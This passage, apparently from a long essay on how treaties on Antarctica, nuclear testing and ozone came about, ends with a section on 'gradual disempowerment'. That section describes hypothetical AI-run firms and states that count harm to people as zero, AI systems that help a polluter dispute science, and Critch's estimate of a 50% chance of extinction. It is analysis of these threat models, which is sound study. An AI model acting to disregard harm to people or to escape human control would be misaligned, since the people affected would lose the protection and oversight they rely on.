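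The illegal CFC-11 slowed the fall in chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%, which is serious if it lasts for decades but can't be detected from the size of the ozone hole in a single year. People can't judge ozone loss by how easily they burn, either. Ultraviolet doses in parts of Europe have risen by up to 20% since 1995, but *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026) attributes four-fifths of that rise to thinner cloud cover.

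### Listening for nuclear tests

Governments have built a system to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the ban is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations, most of which now operate: 170 detect tremors in the ground, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. Tremors and sounds can show where and when something exploded, but only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release very little. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

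The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, something the negotiators of 1958 to 1963 never agreed on. But no country can demand a visit until the treaty takes effect, and nine more countries, including the United States, Russia and China, must ratify it first.

This gap became more important after 30 October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked his officials for proposals on whether Russia should prepare for tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of holding a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection, much as Albert Latter had warned a cheat might. China denied it, and the head of the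 organisation that runs the sensors said they had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The sensors could miss a very small, muffled explosion, so neither the lack of a detection nor the accusation alone proves whether China held a test.

Member governments share the cost of the network, and the United States pays the most. If the United States stopped paying, the organisation would have to find the money elsewhere or let stations deteriorate. The United States would lose less than most, because it has its own satellites and sensors. Smaller countries would have no independent evidence in a dispute like the one over China, and would have to rely on what the nuclear powers chose to tell them.

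### Visiting each other's stations in Antarctica

Antarctica has no inspectorate, so governments exercise their right to inspect each other's stations at their own expense. Together they have averaged roughly one round of inspections a year, and a few with ships and aircraft in the region, such as Australia, Britain, New Zealand and the United States, have carried out many of them. The inspectors visit several stations, often for only a few hours each, and report to the next treaty meeting, but they cannot order changes.

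Inspections are probably enough to keep out what governments feared in 1959. A missile base would need construction, fuel and a large crew, and other countries would notice the ships. Inspections work less well for the mining ban, because research and prospecting can look the same to an inspector. Surveys at sea are even harder to check, because inspectors have no right to board a ship while it is surveying. If the few governments that carry out inspections stopped, the others would still have the right to inspect, but many could not afford to.

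### Pollution the ozone treaty does not cover

Monitoring compliance also cannot protect a commons from harm that no treaty forbids. For example, rocket exhaust can damage the ozone layer, but it is not among the chemicals whose production and use the Montreal Protocol limits.

When Stolarski and Cicerone studied rocket exhaust in 1973, launches were too rare to do much damage. In 2025 there were more than 300, and their emissions had almost quadrupled in five years. *Выбросы от космических запусков выросли в 4 раза* (2026) reports these figures and describes a new database from a team led by the University of New Hampshire. The total is small compared with emissions from transport, but rockets release part of it directly into the stratosphere. *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth’s Ozone Layer* (Stanley, 2026) reports that solid fuels, which release chlorine, appear to be the worst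 for ozone.

Estimates of the damage are modest so far. *We fixed the ozone crisis once* (Gunn, 2026) cites a study in which rockets reduce ozone by 0.17% by 2030 if launches grow slowly and by 0.29% if they grow very fast. Gunn treats these figures as yearly losses and concludes that rockets will cancel the treaty's benefits. But he also says that ozone fell by only about 0.03% a year between 1996 and 2020, which is hard to reconcile with rockets alone already destroying at least three times that much, as they were by his account. The figures make more sense as the total reduction at a given time. Ozone over the northern middle latitudes is still about 2% below its level before 1980, so rockets would slow the recovery without cancelling it.

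Satellites falling back to Earth are a less familiar problem. To keep orbits clear, regulators and industry standards require operators to bring old satellites down, and they encourage designs that burn up completely so that no debris hits anyone. AIRL Working Group's *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026) points out that the metal ends up as particles and gases in the upper atmosphere, where scientists have few measurements and do not yet know its effects. More satellites burn up each year, according to Aviation Week's *Effect Of Spacecraft On Ozone Layer And Climate Worries Researchers* (2026).

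The working group wants measurement campaigns urgently, because the rocket industry is expanding much faster than anyone can assess its effects. No one had observed ozone loss from CFCs when Molina and Rowland warned about them in 1974 either, but people could stop buying a product that contained them. Few people choose a rocket fuel, and the ozone treaty does not require them to report what they release.

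## Which advocates made the difference?

The only advocates common to all three treaties were officials or diplomats who wanted an agreement and could reach the people with the power to make it. Scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, but they had little visible influence on the American decision to share Antarctica. Parents made fallout a political problem, but no mass campaign demanded the Antarctic Treaty.

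| | Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the danger | Diplomats and military planners who feared rival bases and claims | Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen, then scientists who measured fallout | Molina and Rowland, then the Halley Bay team |
| Who was alarmed | Governments, and later Argentines worried about fallout | Parents, scientists and governments outside the Cold War blocs | American shoppers, then campaigners in several countries |
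| Who took the demand into government | Daniels in Washington; Argentina's delegates on nuclear explosions | Macmillan, Nehru and Cousins | Benedick, EPA officials and senators |
| What the substitute was | None, and there was little to replace | Underground testing | Cheaper propellants for sprays; chemicals still in development for most other uses |
| What the rivals gave up | Bases, new claims and nuclear explosions, few of which they had planned | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Half their use of the main CFCs by 1998 |

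### Five explanations and what they predict

If Haas is right about expert networks, a government should act when experts who agree with each other gain access to its officials, and hold back when they do not. Haas and his contributors looked for this pattern by comparing the same government at different times, and by comparing governments with active experts to governments without them.

Other scholars start from national interest. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, sort countries by how badly a problem would harm them, which they call ecological vulnerability, and by what it would cost them to act:

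| | Low cost of action | High cost of action |
|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Low vulnerability | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers can be expected to demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with intermediates and bystanders in between. Countries can move between these groups. Cheaper technology can turn an intermediate into a pusher, and new evidence of harm can turn a bystander into one.

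Some political scientists give the credit to the most powerful country, which may gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it for everyone. If they are right, we should expect treaties to follow that country's wishes. If public pressure counts most, governments would act where voters are frightened and give them what they ask for. If everything depends on whether substitutes exist, treaties would ban only what people can replace.

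These explanations overlap. Experts can raise a government's estimate of its country's vulnerability, and a substitute lowers the cost of action, so the grid of vulnerability and cost can include most of the rival explanations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that science and public concern shape what governments want. This flexibility makes the grid hard to refute unless someone measures vulnerability and cost separately from how countries behaved.

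They measured both, with mixed results. The predictions largely held on ozone. On acid rain in Europe, only the pushers behaved as expected, and most other countries did little. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also report that another scholar, Rowlands, tested the grid on climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. He expected three kinds of response, so random guesses would have got about eight right.

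Critics have suggested dropping vulnerability and looking only at costs. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that costs cannot explain why any country would pay for protection. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered.

### Same science, opposite positions

The United States and the European Community had the same research on ozone in 1987, so the research alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Almost any of the other differences between them could, so it is hard to tell which mattered. A chart of Haas's network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Benedick and his superior John Negroponte alongside Rowland, Molina and other scientists working in America. Under Germany it lists only the meteorologist Paul Crutzen, and under Britain only Joseph Farman. American shoppers had cut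 their demand for spray cans by more than half, whereas Sunstein describes the public in most European countries as relatively indifferent. European companies also had more to lose, because they still sold CFCs for sprays.

It is more useful to compare the United States in 1982 with the United States in 1983. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks indicated that they would not have banned CFC sprays in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. A year later, their government was asking other countries to copy the ban. The United States had not become more powerful, forecasts of ozone loss were still mild, and DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes. But the EPA had a new head, William Ruckelshaus, and Sunstein, citing Edward Parson, thinks this had something to do with the change.

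The new position also offered Americans some protection at little or no extra expense, because the United States was asking other countries to do what it had already done. Officials probably mattered most at this stage, but they were not yet asking American companies for anything.

By 1987 they were, and the earlier spray-can ban had made that easier by leaving American companies with less CFC business to defend. The shoppers of the 1970s therefore influenced the treaty, even though most of them had probably stopped thinking about ozone by then. Comparing public opinion in 1987 alone would miss this effect.

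The grid classes the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, yet both supported large cuts by the end. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta partly explain this. They found that falling costs made countries more willing to accept strict ozone rules, and that countries whose firms had replacement technology to sell favoured stricter rules. But if they are right, a government's place on the grid depends on what its companies expect to invent, which is hard for anyone outside those companies to measure.

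### Where voters had little say

Public pressure explains what the test ban covered better than why governments signed it. People who wanted all testing to stop got a treaty that ended only most of the fallout. Governments reached their main bargain on Antarctica without a mass campaign, so public pressure is not always necessary. It may have been unnecessary there because the treaty required them to give up so little.

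The Soviet Union signed both Cold War treaties although its leaders never faced a competitive election. Khrushchev could and did ignore Sakharov, but he had less control over his quarrel with China, his fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and the terms Washington was willing to offer. Leaders without voters still need things from other governments, which can sometimes put pressure on them when their own citizens cannot. Western campaigners could not pressure Khrushchev directly, but they helped keep a partial ban on offer until he wanted one.

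The record of great-power leadership is uneven too. American officials called the Antarctic conference and pushed hardest for cuts in CFCs. But the United States lost to Argentina when it opposed a complete ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and to Australia and France when it wanted regulated mining there. Both times, it needed the agreement of smaller countries that were willing to withhold it. A powerful country can do much to start negotiations, but it cannot dictate the result when a treaty needs everyone's consent.

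The availability of substitutes explains the test ban better than it explains the other two treaties, because the ban prohibited the tests that governments could move underground and permitted the rest. It explains the ozone agreement less well, since governments agreed to halve CFC use before companies had replacements ready for most uses.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the most useful failure to compare with the Montreal Protocol, because many of the same governments negotiated both. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and required no cuts from developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It took effect in 2005, and Sunstein reports that many of its members were not meeting their obligations.

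The two sides of the ozone dispute had also changed places, with Europe now wanting binding limits and the United States resisting them. This counts against the idea that Europeans are naturally greener or Americans naturally hostile to environmental treaties. Sunstein thinks both reversals followed from what each side expected to gain and lose. The EPA had expected the ozone treaty's benefits to the United States to far exceed its cost. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the most likely American cost at $325 billion, more than ten times the EPA's figure for Montreal even after adjusting for inflation. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if everyone complied.

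European governments had promised less than it seemed. Germany had to cut its emissions by 8%, but they had already fallen by 10% since 1990 because reunification had closed much of East Germany's industry. Britain had the same target, and its emissions were already down 5%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had dropped to 70% of that. Kyoto's trading system allowed it to sell the difference to countries that had missed their targets.

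Europe also had more to fear from a warmer climate. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduce estimates of the damage from 2.5°C of warming as a share of national income:

| | Estimated yearly damage |
|---|---|
| India | 4.93% |
| Western Europe | 2.83% |
| United States | 0.45% |
| China | 0.22% |
| Russia | a gain of 0.65% |

These figures fit the grid well. Europe was a pusher because it was highly vulnerable and its targets were cheap to meet, while the United States, with low vulnerability and expensive targets, was a dragger. Russia expected to gain from warming but ratified anyway, presumably in part because of the prospect of selling permits. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would call that prospect a side payment, like the ozone treaty's fund for poorer countries.

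Orszag, then head of the US Congressional Budget Office, and Dinan, his adviser on climate, doubt that the damage figures include enough of the danger, because the estimates treat a small chance of catastrophe as a modest, certain loss. For example, a 2% chance of losing a quarter of the world's income would count the same as a sure loss of 0.5%. People who buy fire insurance do not weigh risks this way, and a government that wanted to insure against the worst outcomes would have had more reason to act than the table suggests.

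Daniel Magraw, an American official from 1992 to 2001, disputes that such figures drove policy at all. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), he recalls no cost-benefit analysis that the departments accepted. He puts more weight on a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter party divisions and, after 2001, an administration close to the oil industry and averse to multilateral agreements. When a staff member asked President Bush why he would not sign, Bush said something to the effect that it would not be cool.

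Sunstein's own evidence partly supports Magraw. One estimate within the Clinton administration was that Kyoto would add four to six cents to the price of a gallon of petrol, while the Department of Energy expected up to 52 cents. Officials could choose whichever figure suited their position on the treaty. Magraw also points out that the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself. In 1997, before the text was final, senators unanimously passed a resolution opposing any agreement that would hurt the economy or exempt developing countries. The resolution was still a clear warning, and neither Clinton nor Bush sent the treaty to the Senate.

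National totals also hide who wins and who loses inside a country. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a reply to a companion paper by Sunstein, gives the example of a carbon tax that replaces other taxes without harming economic growth. The country as a whole would lose nothing, but the industries that paid the most would still organise to stop it. Ministries can also disagree. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that Britain's environment department was willing to sign a treaty on sulphur pollution until Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it.

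In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue that domestic fights over who bears the cost explain climate politics better than free-riding, where each country leaves the work to others. They find surprisingly weak evidence for free-riding. The ozone case suggests that both matter. DuPont wanted a treaty that bound its foreign competitors because it worried that other countries would leave the work to America, and the spray-can ban had weakened resistance at home.

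Ordinary people could also act more easily on ozone than on climate. Giving up spray cans took little effort, and skin cancer was easy to picture. Most people had no equally easy purchase to give up to protect the climate. Kyoto also lacked Montreal's trade restrictions, so countries that stayed out or missed their targets faced no comparable penalty.

### How much three successes can prove

The three treaties are a biased sample because governments signed all of them. Anything they have in common might be just as common among failures. Kyoto, for example, had agreement among many scientists, public concern in several countries and an advocate near the top of the American government, Vice President Al Gore. Anyone who looked only at Montreal might conclude that these were enough for a treaty to succeed.

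Three cases are also too few to separate five explanations. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and three treaties cover at most three. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta make the same complaint about a study of acid rain in which the possible causes far outnumbered the countries. More cases would help, but historians would still disagree about whether, say, public pressure was "present" in Argentina in 1959.

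Many ozone histories also come from people who worked on the treaty. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe their contributors as "intimately involved" in protecting the ozone layer. Stephen Andersen managed ozone policy at the EPA while he co-chaired the treaty's technology panel, according to the biographical note in the history he wrote with Nancy Sherman. He later became research director at the environmental institute IGSD, which hosts *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) on its website. That paper calls the treaty "proof that humans can organize to protect the global commons". One success does prove that this is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it will happen.

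Participants know things that outsiders do not, and the declassified records behind the other two treaties also have gaps. Any distortion in participants' accounts is probably in emphasis. People who attended the meetings tend to remember them as decisive, and may give less credit to a factory manager or a shopper they never met.

The economists Sandler and Murdoch (1994) raise a more basic doubt about Montreal in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*. They suggest that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation", because many countries cut their CFC use earlier and further than it required and so may have been acting in their own interest. Sunstein accepts that they made these cuts but doubts that they would have made all of them without the treaty, since governments and companies could see the limits coming. Sandler and Murdoch's doubt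 is most reasonable for the modest cuts of 1987 and harder to apply to the complete phase-out, which depended on research that the treaty encouraged and on payments to poorer countries.

### What the treaties had in common

The failures are a check on any list of conditions. Three were present in all three treaties, and at least one of them was missing from each failure:

- **Someone inside government wanted an agreement and had access to the people who could approve it.** Kyoto had this too, so it is not enough.
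- **Each main rival kept what it valued most.** Countries kept their territorial claims, weapons designers kept underground tests, and chemical companies kept half their market while they worked on replacements. China and Russia have not found terms like these for marine reserves around Antarctica, where they want to keep fishing.
- **Rivals could detect or punish a serious breach without having to trust one another.** They had inspections in Antarctica, sensors outside each other's borders for nuclear tests, and trade restrictions for CFCs. The complete test ban failed largely because negotiators could not agree on this.

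The second condition risks being circular, because governments that sign a treaty have by definition found its terms acceptable. It is useful only if someone can identify in advance what each side will refuse to give up. Daniels and his colleagues could do that for territorial claims. The American negotiators at Kyoto could have done it too, since the Senate had told them five months earlier what it would reject.

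Other conditions were present in only some of the cases:

- **An alarmed public with leverage** mattered for the test ban and for ozone, but in Antarctica only for the article on nuclear explosions.
- **Experts who agreed on both the cause and the remedy** mattered most for ozone. Scientists who studied fallout could show that strontium was rising, but physicists disagreed about whether a test ban was wise or even possible to check.
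- **A substitute** was ready for nuclear tests, but only partly ready for CFCs.
- **Companies that expected to profit** mattered only for ozone.

A condition can be missing from one treaty and still be indispensable to another. Without chemists, nobody would have known that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, and Benedick would have had no reason to negotiate. The diplomats who negotiated the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 understood the threat of a Soviet missile base without scientific help. Fear of fallout is an intermediate case, because it did more to shape the test ban than to bring it about. A commons depends more on experts when the harm is harder to see. The more an agreement threatens the interests of powerful companies or ministries, the more its supporters need voters, customers or other governments that can punish refusal.

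### Who had no advocate

The grid can predict what a country will want, but not whether the country will get it. Estimates that Orszag and Dinan reproduce suggest that India stood to lose more than ten times as large a share of its income to warming as the United States did. India had produced about 2% of the world's past emissions, compared with America's 29%, and its income per person was under $1,000 a year. A country in that position has strong reason to complain but very little leverage over rich countries.

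Poorer countries had a similar problem over ozone, because the American case for the treaty relied mainly on skin cancer, a smaller threat to people with darker skin. A rough estimate of the worldwide benefits, based on a Canadian study ten years after the signing, included $459 billion in avoided damage to fisheries, farms and materials. Fishermen and farmers of every skin colour had an interest in the treaty, but the American figures that helped win the argument in Washington did not depend on the benefits to them.

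Future generations, at least in the United States, did better than one might expect. Governments usually count a future benefit as worth less than a present one, but the analysts in Washington discounted future lives relatively little. Sunstein cites an economist who sees this as a kind of altruism towards later generations.

Even a sincere advocate may ask for the wrong thing on someone else's behalf. The reply to Sunstein's companion paper describes a hypothetical case in which Bangladesh has a legal right to stop American emissions. Bangladesh might prefer to give up that right in return for aid and protection against disasters, which could help its people sooner than lower emissions would. The Marshall Islanders, who petitioned the UN in 1954, had no such right to bargain with.

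## Would human advocates still have leverage if AI systems ran firms and states?

The United States could ignore the Marshall Islanders' petition against nuclear tests because it did not need their votes, money or labour. American parents who worried about strontium in milk could withhold all three. If AI systems did most of the work of firms, laboratories and governments, most people's leverage might be closer to the islanders' than to the parents'.

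*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose this leverage without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying. In this account, people influence firms and states deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. Pay for labour equals about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments also need people to pay taxes, work in ministries and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse orders. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of both kinds of influence as AI systems replace people. Each firm or government hands over more work to AI because rivals that do so get ahead.

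### What oil money does to governments

Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, already need their people less than other states do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect that if governments come to rely on taxing AI, ministers would similarly lose a financial reason to look after people whose work no longer brought in much revenue.

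Irwin and his co-authors use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, taxes on labour can raise at most about 46% of GDP when labour earns 60% of all income, but at most 9.5% when it earns 10%.

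A government could tax AI instead, but it might have less money to spare than an oil state. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models European welfare states, finds that automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output, because income shifts towards capital, which governments tax more lightly than labour. If spending on public services rises as fast as output, the strain on the budget grows. Such a government would be short of money and less dependent on its workers, so it would have a reason to spend less on them.

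Oil does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so elections and courts can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But every oil state still needs people to run its hospitals, police and army. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that taxes matter much and thinks this need for workers matters more. If he is right, the comparison with oil states understates the danger, because AI could both provide the revenue and do the work.

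Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income from the proceeds. The drawback, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that people would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on them, which would give ministers leverage over voters.

### From lost leverage to an unprotected commons

Applied to something like the ozone layer, the argument has four premises:

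1. Past advocates for a commons had leverage because decision-makers depended on people.
2. AI labour weakens that dependence.
3. Some kinds of damage hurt people badly and machines hardly at all.
4. Institutions that compete with one another have little reason to stop damage that costs them nothing.

If all four are true, institutions run by AI would have less reason than today's to protect a commons that people need.

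Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI will weaken this dependence. The same dependence may have given advocates for the commons their leverage, though this is an inference from the three treaties. It fits the Montreal Protocol, where shoppers gave up spray cans, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, where parents wrote to senators about fallout. It hardly fits the Antarctic Treaty, which governments signed mostly because they feared each other. Two rival states run by AI might have the same reason to keep missile bases off the continent.

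Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result. He lists pollution and resource depletion among the possible causes. The 50% figure is a personal estimate, and it is harder to accept than the idea that pollution could kill people while machines carry on. A factory with no human workers or customers could keep running in air that nobody could breathe.

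*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) comes closest to the claim about competing institutions. In one of its scenarios, automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they are faster, and eventually they can supply all their own needs. Neither production nor sales then gives them a reason to protect human well-being. The scenario is fictional and concerns human welfare in general, so applying it to treaties between rival states is again an inference.

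### The ozone case with AI in charge

Suppose a company introduces a new coolant that destroys ozone as CFCs did. AI systems run the producers, most of the laboratories and most of the environmental regulator, but people get skin cancer as easily as before.

AI laboratories might notice the danger sooner than people did. Farman's team and NASA both lost time checking readings they did not trust, and a system that compared every station and satellite each day could have avoided much of this delay. But someone must first decide to look, and a laboratory that took on only profitable work might never do so. Molina and Rowland investigated what happened to CFCs in the air although no customer wanted to know.

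People might also be less able to find out for themselves. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that when AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people can learn enough to become experts. Molina and Shanklin both held junior posts when they made their discoveries about ozone.

If the warning did get out, people would probably object as strongly as they did in the 1970s. AI could help them, since *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that citizens' groups with good AI agents could draft policy proposals and manage campaigns. But the American boycott put pressure on companies because shoppers bought the spray cans. If data centres bought most of the new coolant, households would have nothing to boycott. The chemical plant would also have no workers to strike or to warn a newspaper.

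Producers would also have less reason to act on their own research. AI systems could warn a producer as DuPont's scientists did in 1986, but the producer would probably act only if it expected someone to impose controls.

Human advocates' leverage would depend largely on the regulator and the legislature. In the 1980s, the ozone layer was defended by some officials and by senators who had to face voters. An AI-run regulator would follow whatever goals its designers had given it. Legislators could still change those goals, but they would have few independent experts to help them judge technical advice. The producers' AI systems could offer respectable reasons to wait, like the mild forecasts of ozone loss in the 1980s.

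President Reagan, who had had skin cancer, also had a personal stake in the ozone layer that an AI system in his place would not have.

### When protection is worth nothing to the decision-maker

In the earlier example, rivals A and B each had to pay 10 to stop polluting, and when either one stopped, both avoided harm worth 6 each. Now suppose the pollution harms only people, and the AI systems that govern A and B count that harm as zero.

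| | B keeps polluting | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps polluting | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B −10 |
| A stops | A −10, B 0 | A −10, B −10 |

Neither government now wants a treaty, because both would be worse off if both stopped. In the earlier notation, a group gains from restraint when *nb* exceeds *c*. If *b*, the benefit each decision-maker sees in its own restraint, is zero, then *nb* is zero no matter how many countries join. Better inspections would not help, because they address distrust between governments that both want a treaty.

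A substitute that cut the cost from 10 to 5 would have ended the original dilemma, but here a government that stopped would still lose 5, and it would lose even if the cost fell to 1. The government would switch only if the substitute cost no more than the product it replaced, as with the cheaper propellants that replaced CFCs in spray cans.

People could still force a government to stop polluting if they could impose a large enough penalty. With a penalty *p*, the government stops when *b* + *p* exceeds *c*. In the original example, a penalty of 5 was enough because the country's own benefit, *b*, was 6. With *b* at zero, the penalty has to exceed 10, and people who have lost their jobs to AI would have less to threaten with.

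Pressure could also come from abroad. A country where people still had influence could restrict trade with the polluters, as the Montreal Protocol's members threatened to do with countries that stayed out. This pressure works only if the polluters need that country's market. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that held AI back to protect human influence would grow more slowly, so the strongest economies would be where people had the least say.

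### Votes, property and resistance

People can vote whether or not they have a job, and Bob Hawke needed the second preferences of environmentally minded Australians, employed or not. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper about liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. If people keep votes that count, the argument about the commons is much weaker.

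Several writers doubt that the votes would count for as much. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects elections to continue while representatives merely approve recommendations in which AI systems have already made the important choices. He also expects visible emergencies to draw attention away from slow, hidden dangers, and ozone loss was a danger of that kind. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI gives its operators power that can bypass the state. If so, winning an election would not be enough to control that power.

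*Polarization by Design* (2025) describes a different problem. Elites who need majority approval can try to change what the majority wants, and AI makes persuasion cheaper. In the paper's model, a single ruling elite gains by dividing the public, while competition between elites can either increase or reduce division. All of this is theory, which gives reasons to expect that votes could lose some of their influence but doesn't measure how much.

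People might also keep their property and become richer but lose influence as consumers. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, that spending would fall from 70% of the economy to 14%, and most companies would have less reason to care what consumers thought. A boycott of hairspray would work as well as ever, because firms that sold to people would still have to please them. But a boycott could do little about pollution from companies that sold only to other companies.

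Courts could protect people as long as governments obeyed their rulings and judges applied laws that people could understand. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will draft and interpret much of the law and make it too complex for ordinary people to use.

People may prevent AI systems from taking over firms and states. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He expects people to organise and resist, perhaps even before the most advanced AI arrives, because they respond to what they think is coming. The ozone case supports him, since Americans began to give up spray cans years before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

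Kulveit and his co-authors discuss resistance, but they think competition between firms and between states will weaken it. Shoppers also lost very little by giving up hairspray, whereas a firm or country that gave up AI might fall behind its rivals. Resistance still seems likely, and it would have the best chance of succeeding early, while employers and governments still needed the people resisting.

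### If AI systems serve people

Developers may succeed in building AI systems that do what people want. If the systems that run governments fully counted harm to people, *b* would be as large as before and the argument would fail, even if people had no leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that it is not enough for each AI system to follow its designers' intentions. A system that faithfully served a CFC producer in 1975 would have helped the company question the science and lobby Congress, as its human employees did. Protecting the ozone layer requires someone who considers the harm to strangers, and whether an AI system could fill that role is a separate question.

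If a few people controlled the AI systems that ran the economy, they would still have some reason to protect the ozone layer, because they would be as exposed to ultraviolet light as anyone else. They might care less about harms they could pay to avoid. thezvi doubts that owners would stay in charge for long, because those who insisted on approving every decision would lose business to those who let their systems act alone.

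The economist Tyler Cowen, whom thezvi quotes, thinks a lasting system of checks and balances is far more likely than an alliance of AI systems against humanity. He says AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude much. This may give some protection against a seizure of power, but it does not protect a commons, because rivals can keep polluting without colluding, as the two in the table do.

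### Machines need stable surroundings too

An economy run by AI systems would still need electricity, cooling, raw materials and working supply chains. Those systems would have their own reasons to prevent floods at data centres or collisions between satellites, and might do so better than governments do now.

An AI-run economy would benefit somewhat from protection against ozone loss and fallout, but probably much less than people would. Of the fisheries, farms and materials that the Montreal Protocol protected, machines would directly need only the materials. They also do not get skin cancer from ozone loss, and they have no bones in which strontium-90 from fallout could collect.

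The overlap would be larger during any transition. As long as firms need human technicians and customers, a pollutant that makes people ill also costs the firms money.

### The Soviet Union signed anyway

The Soviet Union signed two of the three treaties without competitive elections, which counts against the claim that advocates needed leverage over every government.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and that its rulers have to fear an uprising or a coup. Sakharov could hand Khrushchev a note because the Soviet Union needed physicists to design its bombs. But Khrushchev ignored the note, and there is little sign that he accepted the partial ban because he feared his own population.

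Soviet leaders also breathed the same air as everyone else, and fallout could reach their families. That gave them some interest in a ban, even with no voters to punish them. This interest was hardly decisive, since the Soviet Union under Khrushchev still exploded a 50-megaton bomb in the atmosphere in October 1961.

The first premise is therefore too strong. A better version is that past decision-makers either depended on people or were at least exposed to the same harm because they were human. AI systems that ran a state on their own might neither depend on people nor share the harm.

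AI-run states could still sign treaties for strategic reasons, since they could worry about their rivals as Khrushchev did about China and West Germany. The terms would probably be different. Public fear of fallout helped produce a treaty that moved tests underground, and a government that did not care about fallout would have no reason to pay extra to test there.

### Losing some influence and losing all of it

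Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Protecting a commons depends mainly on how much weight decision-makers still give to harm to people, whether because they care or because people can make them.

The EPA's ozone figures show how far that weight could fall before a government had no reason to act. The agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States $21 billion, whether or not other countries took part.

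| Weight the government gives to the benefits | Acting alone is worth | A world treaty is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| 2% | $27 billion | $72 billion |
| 1% | $14 billion | $36 billion |
| 0.5% | $7 billion | $18 billion |

At a weight of 2%, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. At 1% it would have gained only with a treaty, and at 0.5% even the treaty would have cost more than it was worth. Real governments do not follow such calculations closely, as the long American delay after the spray-can ban shows, so in practice protection would probably fail well before the weight fell to 1%.

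A partial loss of influence would therefore do the most damage where protection is expensive. If a treaty's benefits are only twice its cost, a government that counts them at less than half their value has no reason to join. Advocates might still win cases like ozone, where a modest cost prevents enormous harm, but lose cases like climate change, where governments already argue about whether the benefits to them justify the expense.

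If people lost all their leverage, better evidence of harm to them would make no difference, and a substitute would help only if it cost no more than what it replaced. AI systems would protect people only when doing so also served the systems' goals or when someone had designed them to do so, and people could not correct a mistake in that design. If people lost only some of their leverage, they could use their remaining votes, money and skills to win some of it back.

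## Could AI systems speak for a commons themselves?

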